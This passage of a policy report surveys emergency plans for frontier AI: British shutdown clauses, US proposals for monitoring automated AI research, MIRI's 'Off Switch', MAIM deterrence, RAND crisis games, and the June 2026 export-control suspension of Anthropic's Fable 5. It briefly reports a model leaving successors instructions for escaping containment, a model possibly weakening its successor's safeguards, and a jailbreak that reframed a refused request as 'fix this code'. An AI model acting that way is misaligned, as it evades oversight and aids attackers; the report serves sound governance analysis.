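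Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work best against dangers that people can foresee and measure. Companies that check themselves may hide problems, while government rules may become too rigid. The policies deal mostly with the first two phases, and the researchers compare them to building codes that focus more on fire resistance than on fire escapes. Officials would still need a separate plan for an AI system that had already escaped.

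China's legislature has not passed a general AI law, although the State Council has repeatedly said one is in preparation. The researchers' requirements for safety policies and catastrophic-risk tests are still only a proposal.

### The case for British emergency powers

Britain's difficulty is that it depends on models that foreign companies build and control. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, with 34 proposals aimed mainly at a long-delayed British AI bill. The plan follows the country's approach to biological threats. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists its four objectives:

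- **Anticipation.** The government obtains information about threats from frontier AI and uses it to assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
- **Prevention.** Government and companies take proportionate measures against known threats.
- **Preparation.** Officials regularly rehearse a national response together with leading AI companies.
- **Response.** The government has strong legal powers to make companies act quickly during an acute incident.

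The emergency powers would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

The think tank argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were too fragile to substitute for them. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might otherwise have to rely on laws that were 20 or 50 years old and not written with AI in mind. He said that when they needed a company to act within hours, they might pull a lever and find that it was "not really attached to anything".

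The plan differs from the European Union's approach, which regulates the models themselves in detail. Shaffer Shane presented emergency preparation as a way to cope without such rules. Britain would then have to accept wider use of more dangerous models than it would like. Their absence could make the plan more acceptable in Washington, where many people regard the EU's law as hostile to American companies. But the government would rely heavily on its emergency response, because it would have done less to keep dangerous models off the market.

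Restricting access also has a limited effect. If a criminal group abroad were using an American model to attack British hospitals, blocking British customers wouldn't stop the attack. The government would need the company to cut off the attackers, so a power to direct companies would be more useful in that case. But a foreign company might refuse, or wait for its own government's approval.

### The peers' shutdown clause

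The idea reached Parliament through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced in November 2025. According to a speech presenting the bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, it updates regulations for energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. It passed the House of Commons on June 16, 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

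Two members of the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, proposed a new clause on "last-resort" powers, soon known as a kill switch. The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would allow regulations that empower the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

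- Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
- An AI system caused or contributed to the problem, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The problem poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act before anyone had died, and without proving that the AI system had escaped its developer's control.

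But the clause does require an existing problem in a network. The minister could probably act if an AI agent had entered the control systems of several power stations, but probably not if a laboratory test showed that a model could design a biological weapon, or if a company's research suddenly became ten times faster. The clause therefore leaves out the two kinds of emergency in which a government might still act before any damage.

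The British proposal's preparations are more thorough. Regulations would have to require data centre operators and AI companies to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up secure communication with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence. Few of the American plans specify so clearly what must happen before a halt can end.

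Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Regulations could also let the minister close premises or have systems turned off if the minister reasonably believed that such an offence had occurred or might be about to occur.

The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. A company could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to award compensation. This right seems to apply when the minister enforces the rules by closing premises or turning systems off, but the clause's cross-references point to the wrong subsections. The clause also doesn't clearly extend the right to the original shutdown order.

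The clause also sets no maximum length for a shutdown and doesn't require the minister to weigh the damage the shutdown would do. Shutting down a data centre could interrupt many services unrelated to the dangerous AI system, possibly including the essential services the bill is supposed to protect. An order against a single AI system would usually do less damage, but a minister might not know which system was responsible.

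Kidron's separate "red lines" clause would act much earlier. AI products would need approval from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, before they became available in the country. Each company would have to show that its product could not cross lines such as resisting shutdown, replicating itself or helping hostile groups develop weapons of mass destruction. The clause would apply to AI products that the regulations class as relevant digital services, and Kidron proposed another amendment to find out whether that category includes chatbots.

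This amounts to a licence for release, with a standard that companies would find very hard to meet, because failing to find a dangerous ability in a model doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

Lords committees of this kind don't hold votes, so members often use amendments to make ministers state their position. On September 4, while the committee was at work, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

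In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported a different criticism a few days later, that British companies would still depend too much on foreign technology. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Commons had already voted 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on that dependence. A country with few alternatives to a foreign model will find it hard to switch that model off.

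### The government's own clause

On October 12 the government said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond. Officials would also look at ways to identify and report near misses, which could reveal a problem before it caused the kind of harm that generally triggers a report under California's law.

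A week later the government proposed its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. It would reach foreign developers through the bill's category of "critical supplier". If a British energy company used an American model, the model's developer could fall within the law even if it had no office in Britain. The same could apply to a developer whose open-weight model someone else had built into a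 product.

These powers come closest to meeting the think tank's request for information. Unlike the peers' shutdown clause, inspections and compulsory tests could reveal a danger before an attack. But they are slower than an order to stop a model, and ministers would still have to decide how to respond to a test result.

Smith accepts that AI creates real risks but objects that the government introduced far-reaching powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine them. This objection is stronger because the details are left to secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject. Consultation would, however, let companies comment.

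Smith's other objection is that companies might respond by releasing their models later in Britain, or not at all. Britain has no developer of its own that makes leading general-purpose models, and its cyber defenders need the best models to find software flaws before attackers do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

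Those figures predate the clause, so they can't show how much difference it would make. They do suggest that the risk of delay is real, but was smaller in Britain than under the EU's more detailed rules. The government could reduce the risk by inspecting only the few developers that essential services depend on and by accepting tests that other governments have already done.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

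In a speech on November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He has also indicated that such principles should come before a separate British AI bill. That would further delay the law for which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote most of its proposals, and leave the cybersecurity bill as the main route to new powers.

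### Crisis tools for several countries

Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, argues that governments should prepare international tools before an AI crisis begins. These include procedures for shutting down models, circuit breakers, ways to distribute software fixes quickly, and direct contacts between diplomats and between technical experts, which it compares to the "red phones" of the Cold War. Leaders would also need to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. Identifying the culprit was also a central problem in RAND's crisis exercises.

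Countries could negotiate the text of a crisis agreement now and bring it into force later. Chatham House believes this would be easier than agreeing on a full treaty, because negotiators could postpone disputes about enforcement, costs and national sovereignty. But those disputes are also the ones most likely to delay a response. A government that had not agreed in advance to shut down a data centre at another country's request would have to decide whether to do so during the emergency.

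Existing international bodies could act sooner, because they can work within their mandates without waiting for a new agreement between governments. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. These bodies could share warnings and coordinate a response, but only a national government could issue a binding order to switch off a model.

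## Plans for a sudden speed-up in AI research

An AI system that speeds up AI research could create an emergency before it has hurt anyone or broken any law. The early evidence would be experiment results, internal test scores and researchers' impressions, and a few companies would hold nearly all of it. Officials who waited for more visible signs might lose their chance to act. If research ran ten times faster, developers would make 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace in the two or three years that new federal rules often take. But officials who acted early might halt valuable work at a company that had only had an unusually productive year.

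### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes handling this uncertainty by gathering information and preparing options. Its August paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), sets out 23 measures. The paper responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research.

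They found clear signs that companies are automating research. In one experiment, Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%.

There was less evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a higher trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If compute runs short or each advance takes more effort than the last, even full automation might only sustain the current pace. Fist and colleagues therefore chose measures that cost little or would be useful even if the speed-up never happened.

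They want frontier developers to disclose five kinds of information:

- general measures of AI progress, such as how well internal systems handle long, messy tasks
- how well AI systems do the parts of AI research, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run
- how far the company has automated its own research, including staff numbers, how often people review AI work, and the gap between internal and public models
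- how the company manages the risks of automated research, and any incidents
- the documents that describe how its models should behave

Only the last two would become legal duties. The Institute for Progress recommends against legally requiring companies to publish the rest, and hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade them to publish it voluntarily. It argues that leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. But the voluntary categories contain the figures most likely to reveal a speed-up, and a company could stop publishing those figures when they became alarming.

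The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill the plan discusses, would go further. Introduced in June 2026, it would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This would alert the government before any harm occurred, but companies and officials could disagree about what counts as "materially".

Incident reports might also show that a model was trying to influence its successors. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions telling future models how to escape containment. Fist and colleagues caution that it was unclear where these notes were left and what they said. They add that a model in charge of building its successor could weaken the successor's safeguards directly.

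### Who would watch for a speed-up

The plan would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. This funding is more than four times CAISI's 2025 budget and above the $59.2 million that the Center for a New American Security proposed. The Institute for Progress considers CAISI's independence more important than its size and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

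CAISI would also place staff inside AI companies, where they could follow major research projects and the use of internal models. This could make up for some of the missing disclosure, but the plan doesn't specify whether a company could refuse to admit them. CAISI could sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise compute for their safety teams. It would then fund, advise and assess the same companies, which could make it harder for CAISI to report that one had become dangerous.

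The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, so warnings about the speed of AI research would go there. CAISI's evaluations would help the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention manage biological risks, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA manage cyber risks, and the Treasury manage financial ones. The NSA would also help AI companies protect themselves against attack.

None of this would reveal a speed-up in China, so the plan would have the NSA, the CIA and the FBI set up a joint unit to gather intelligence on Chinese regulators, AI executives, leading researchers and chip companies. Its analysts would warn senior officials if Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. The three agencies would also help American companies guard against spies, including AI agents sent to steal research.

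### What would happen after a speed-up

Under the plan, CAISI would write guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent testers. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and list steps to take at particular levels of capability. The plan itself does not specify a threshold.

If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move researchers and compute away from the riskiest automated research. The company could instead use them to serve customers, develop new applications, or work on AI safety and defences against AI attacks. The Institute for Progress expects that even then, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

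Agreeing on the threshold in advance could make a limit acceptable to people who doubt that a speed-up is possible, because they never expect anyone to reach it. It would also give people who fear a speed-up a commitment to respond.

The plan doesn't specify the incentives or what the government would do if a company ignored them. A company that believed it was weeks ahead of its rivals would have good reason to turn down a mild incentive, much as the executives in Wasil and colleagues' 2024 scenario refuse to pause. The plan also doesn't call for the government or companies to commit to the guidelines, on the grounds that the guidelines are mainly useful for making both sides think through what they would do.

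### Checking that rivals slow down too

An American company that slowed down would worry about Chinese competitors. The plan estimates the US lead at about eight months, and tighter controls on chips and on copying American models might extend it to more than two years. But if American developers paused during a speed-up and a rival's research ran at ten times the normal speed, the rival would close an eight-month gap in about 24 days.

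Six of the 23 measures therefore concern ways to verify how other companies or countries use their chips:

- meters that record a data centre's power use or similar signals, to infer what kind of work it is doing
- security features in chips that can confirm how someone has used them without revealing private data
- spot checks that rerun a small sample of a data centre's work
- AI inspectors that examine confidential records, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then erase what they saw

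None of these technologies is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The plan proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop them, with research programmes, shared test hardware and a pilot data centre. In one proposed contest, each team would get a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements about its use. Teams could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving another team had cheated.

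Until verification technology is ready, intelligence agencies would have to find foreign data centres and work out what they were being used for. The Institute for Progress warns that without better verification, governments may be unable to limit the most dangerous research without limiting other research too, and "pacing" could become a general pause.

### Building the ability to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks a general pause will be necessary. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of MIRI's technical governance team argued in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use around the world.

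The switch would have several levels, which could differ in how long a halt lasted and which activities it covered. Barnett and Scher describe three stages of a full halt:

1. Governments deal with any immediate danger, such as an AI system that has escaped.
2. A pause of months or years gives them time to negotiate and set up monitoring.
3. A moratorium lasts until researchers can show that development is safe to resume, which might take decades.

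If the United States had a large enough lead, it could begin the pause alone and use the time to negotiate with China. Otherwise both countries would have to pause together.

The best argument for the switch applies even if MIRI is too pessimistic and an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Governments could build it without committing to use it, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists or stolen models. Negotiating and building it would also take far longer than a rapid speed-up would allow.

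Much of the design is unfinished, because the paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions. These questions include who should control the switch, which findings should activate it, and whether the US President could legally halt AI development tomorrow. Barnett and Scher recognise that false alarms would be damaging but think acting too late could be fatal. They also rate the danger of lasting authoritarian control as moderate, and suggest reducing it through a treaty that binds every country equally.

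The main published objection to moratoriums in general is that rival powers would not keep to one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published two months before MIRI's paper, argues that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid. Without verification, each country would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own research.

This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but Barnett and Scher propose monitoring and enforcement, mainly by controlling AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They acknowledge that better algorithms, computing spread across many sites, and new chip factories could weaken this control. Their plan therefore depends on verification technology that hardly anyone is developing yet.

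### Deterring a race with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead of a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI or losing control of its AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

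A research speed-up is central to the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year. The paper argues that a country that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that a rival would have reason to intervene whether it expected the project to succeed or fail.

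Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Their example has five rungs:

| Rung | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
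| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Countries could eventually agree on joint off-switches.

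The plan is attractive because it could work between governments that don't trust each other. Neither has to sign a treaty, because each already has some ability to spy on and disrupt the other's projects. Large data centres are also hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

The main published objection is that governments can't observe their rivals' AI progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, since a new algorithm could matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. A country might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless cloud computing project. Because a sudden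 advance would leave little time to check, each side might also feel pressure to strike first.

This objection is especially serious for a research speed-up, which could happen inside existing data centres without new construction that satellites could photograph. A later reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argues that the race to build superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government judge whether a rival is months or years from a breakthrough.

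MAIM also conflicts with the Institute for Progress plan over security. The Institute wants to protect American weights even from foreign governments, while Hendrycks and colleagues would aim only to keep out terrorists and insiders. They think stopping a superpower is implausible and that trying could raise tensions. Barnett and Scher point out that this target is narrow, because security must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work.

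### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might handle such crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions differ. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. A later RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, reports hundreds of simulations.

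*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a research speed-up. RAND ran it six times. Players first learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

Players often responded by trying to speed up American development, suggesting investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

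The players lacked a way to check the company's claim or to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted an established framework for working with AI companies. A real speed-up might be harder to handle, because the company might not come forward as it did in the scenario. The result suggests that some officials may treat evidence of a speed-up as a reason to go faster, so better information won't necessarily lead to caution.

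The robot insurgency cyberattack exercise described earlier tested a later stage. Its four runs had 50 player places, 17 for current or former government officials and the rest for analysts. In the scenario, the first attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles by taking over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to shut down the most vulnerable systems but didn't know which ones those were, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

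The players favoured some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Once they knew that AI agents had launched it, they looked for ways to strike back, from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems and a private channel to China, none of which they could have set up in a week.

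In a third scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the 119 participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

### Measures that could serve as triggers

None of these plans sets a speed of AI research at which a government should act. Barnett and Scher come closest, listing a fivefold boost to AI research as one possible test of whether a model is too dangerous to let spread. The Institute for Progress says developers disclose most of the relevant figures only in a limited way or not at all, so officials would now have little data on which to base a trigger.

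One candidate is the share of research that AI does on its own, which had reached 26% at Anthropic by August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This share is a poor direct measure of how fast research goes. If AI finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumption, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

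The company controls the data, so the figure could change because the company classified work differently, even if the research stayed the same. If restrictions began at 50%, a company could stay below that threshold by having an employee formally lead projects that AI was actually running. A company looking for investors might instead exaggerate the figure.

Another candidate is the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would need for the same work. METR's data from January 2026, which Fist and colleagues cite, suggested that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. A much shorter doubling time might be a trigger.

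A shorter doubling time wouldn't prove that research had sped up. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth trying, and the evidence that AI is getting better at this is less clear. A company whose AI writes excellent code might still have too little compute to run all its experiments. Officials would also need results from several new models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release.

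METR isn't part of any AI company, so a developer couldn't change this figure by relabelling its own work. But METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. Its results might therefore cover only public models while a speed-up was already under way inside a company.

Broad capability tests measure progress more directly, but the results from Anthropic and Epoch AI conflict. Anthropic was assessing its own models, while Epoch AI may have missed progress in unreleased models. An evaluator with access to internal models could run both sets of tests on them.

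Any of these measures could justify an inspection, though none is strong enough to justify a halt. A law could require developers to report AI's share of their research every month, using a fixed definition, and to let outside evaluators test their internal models. If that share rose sharply or the test results suddenly jumped, the law would let CAISI send in a team within days. The inspectors could give similar research tasks to groups with and without the newest model and compare how long they took. A false alarm would take up some of the company's staff time. A confirmed speed-up could lead to stricter requirements, such as the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

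## How Washington took two models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded within hours by switching both off for everyone. The government relied on export rules, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. It used none of the triggers, inspections or written guidelines that planners had proposed.

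### From voluntary review to shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review of AI models before release but did not require licensing. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold for review.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, when most of those 60 days remained. The two share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its models to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security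 Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. NewsTimes (2026) reported that Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

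The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed online.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found one for Fable. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, the researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added more, and asked several models to review it. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code".

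Given this kind of prompt, Fable found several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

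Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to CEPA, the company also denies that officials ever genuinely asked it to cooperate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

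Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. The result is good evidence that the behaviour Amazon found was not unusually dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible, since a determined attacker would have kept trying.

The government's evidence is harder to assess. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, so the two accounts don't strictly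 contradict each other. Outsiders would need to see the government's evaluation to know whether Fable's safeguards had one.

### How the restrictions ended

Mythos returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations use it without a licence. These were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic.

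Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back online the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported, but another developer couldn't test its model against that standard.

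Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company built it in under three weeks, so a deadline for fixing the flaw might have achieved the same result without a worldwide shutdown. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, officials would have needed a way to enforce that deadline.

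### The legal route

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. New controls usually go through rulemaking, in which the public can comment on a draft. BIS can skip this step by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China.

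The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines:

- The Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

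The second ground fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. The first ground may have required more procedural steps than Commerce took. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires. Kessler later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review for an "is informed" letter.

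The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

It is unclear whether letting someone use a model remotely counts as an export. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable a question. The model runs on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border, not the weights or the source code.

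Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought BIS didn't already have that power.

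Commerce could argue that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, but giving a foreigner that version doesn't count as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that some of the answers might be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use restricted items, and instructions for a cyber weapon could qualify. But this would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block those answers, which the two sides dispute.

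Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked a court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to rule quickly.

### Other powers already on the books

Officials could try other routes without waiting for Congress, but each has a weakness:

| Existing power | Possible use | Main weakness |
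|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Restrict one company's exports immediately | May not cover remote use |
| Published export classification | Apply one rule to every model with certain capabilities | The administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights |
| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreigners, including some cloud services | The law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers |
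| Executive Order 13873, on threats from foreign technology | Restrict dealings that foreign adversaries could exploit | The order's main purpose is to control imports |

A published classification would come closest to a proper trigger. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary holding category in its control list once it had identified which technical characteristics were dangerous. Developers would then know in advance which models the government was worried about, though this still wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export.

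All four powers also depend on some foreign connection. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since updated its privacy policy to state that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Another order might therefore leave American users, including any criminals, with full access.

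Export controls would be an even weaker response to a model escaping or a sudden speed-up in AI research. A company's American staff could keep running the model internally. The order would also lock out foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that they may be among the people best able to fix the problem.

### The response as an emergency plan

The government showed that it could act quickly when it restricted Fable three days after the model's release. The company complied the same evening. Few of the published plans provide for a faster response. However, the government's response lacked most of what a plan should contain.

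The warning came from Amazon, which was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Official testers had examined Fable before its release, but the government acted only after Amazon's report. The report was a useful backup to official testing, though a competitor may also have commercial reasons to raise an alarm.

No published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to trigger government action. The executive order's planned threshold might not have settled this either, because it would measure a model's cyber capabilities, not the strength of its safeguards. The House members asked what evidence Commerce required and whether it had evaluated other models against the same standard.

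After the episode, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they make possible
- how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack
- how easily others could find the technique

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A scale like this could give officials a reason to leave one model online and restrict another. But companies that sell the models are drafting the scale, and the government would need its own testers to check their scores.

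By Sacks's account, officials informally asked for a fix before imposing the ban. They had no prepared options in between, such as limiting Fable to vetted customers while Anthropic worked on the flaw. They did limit Mythos this way two weeks later, as they eased the restrictions.

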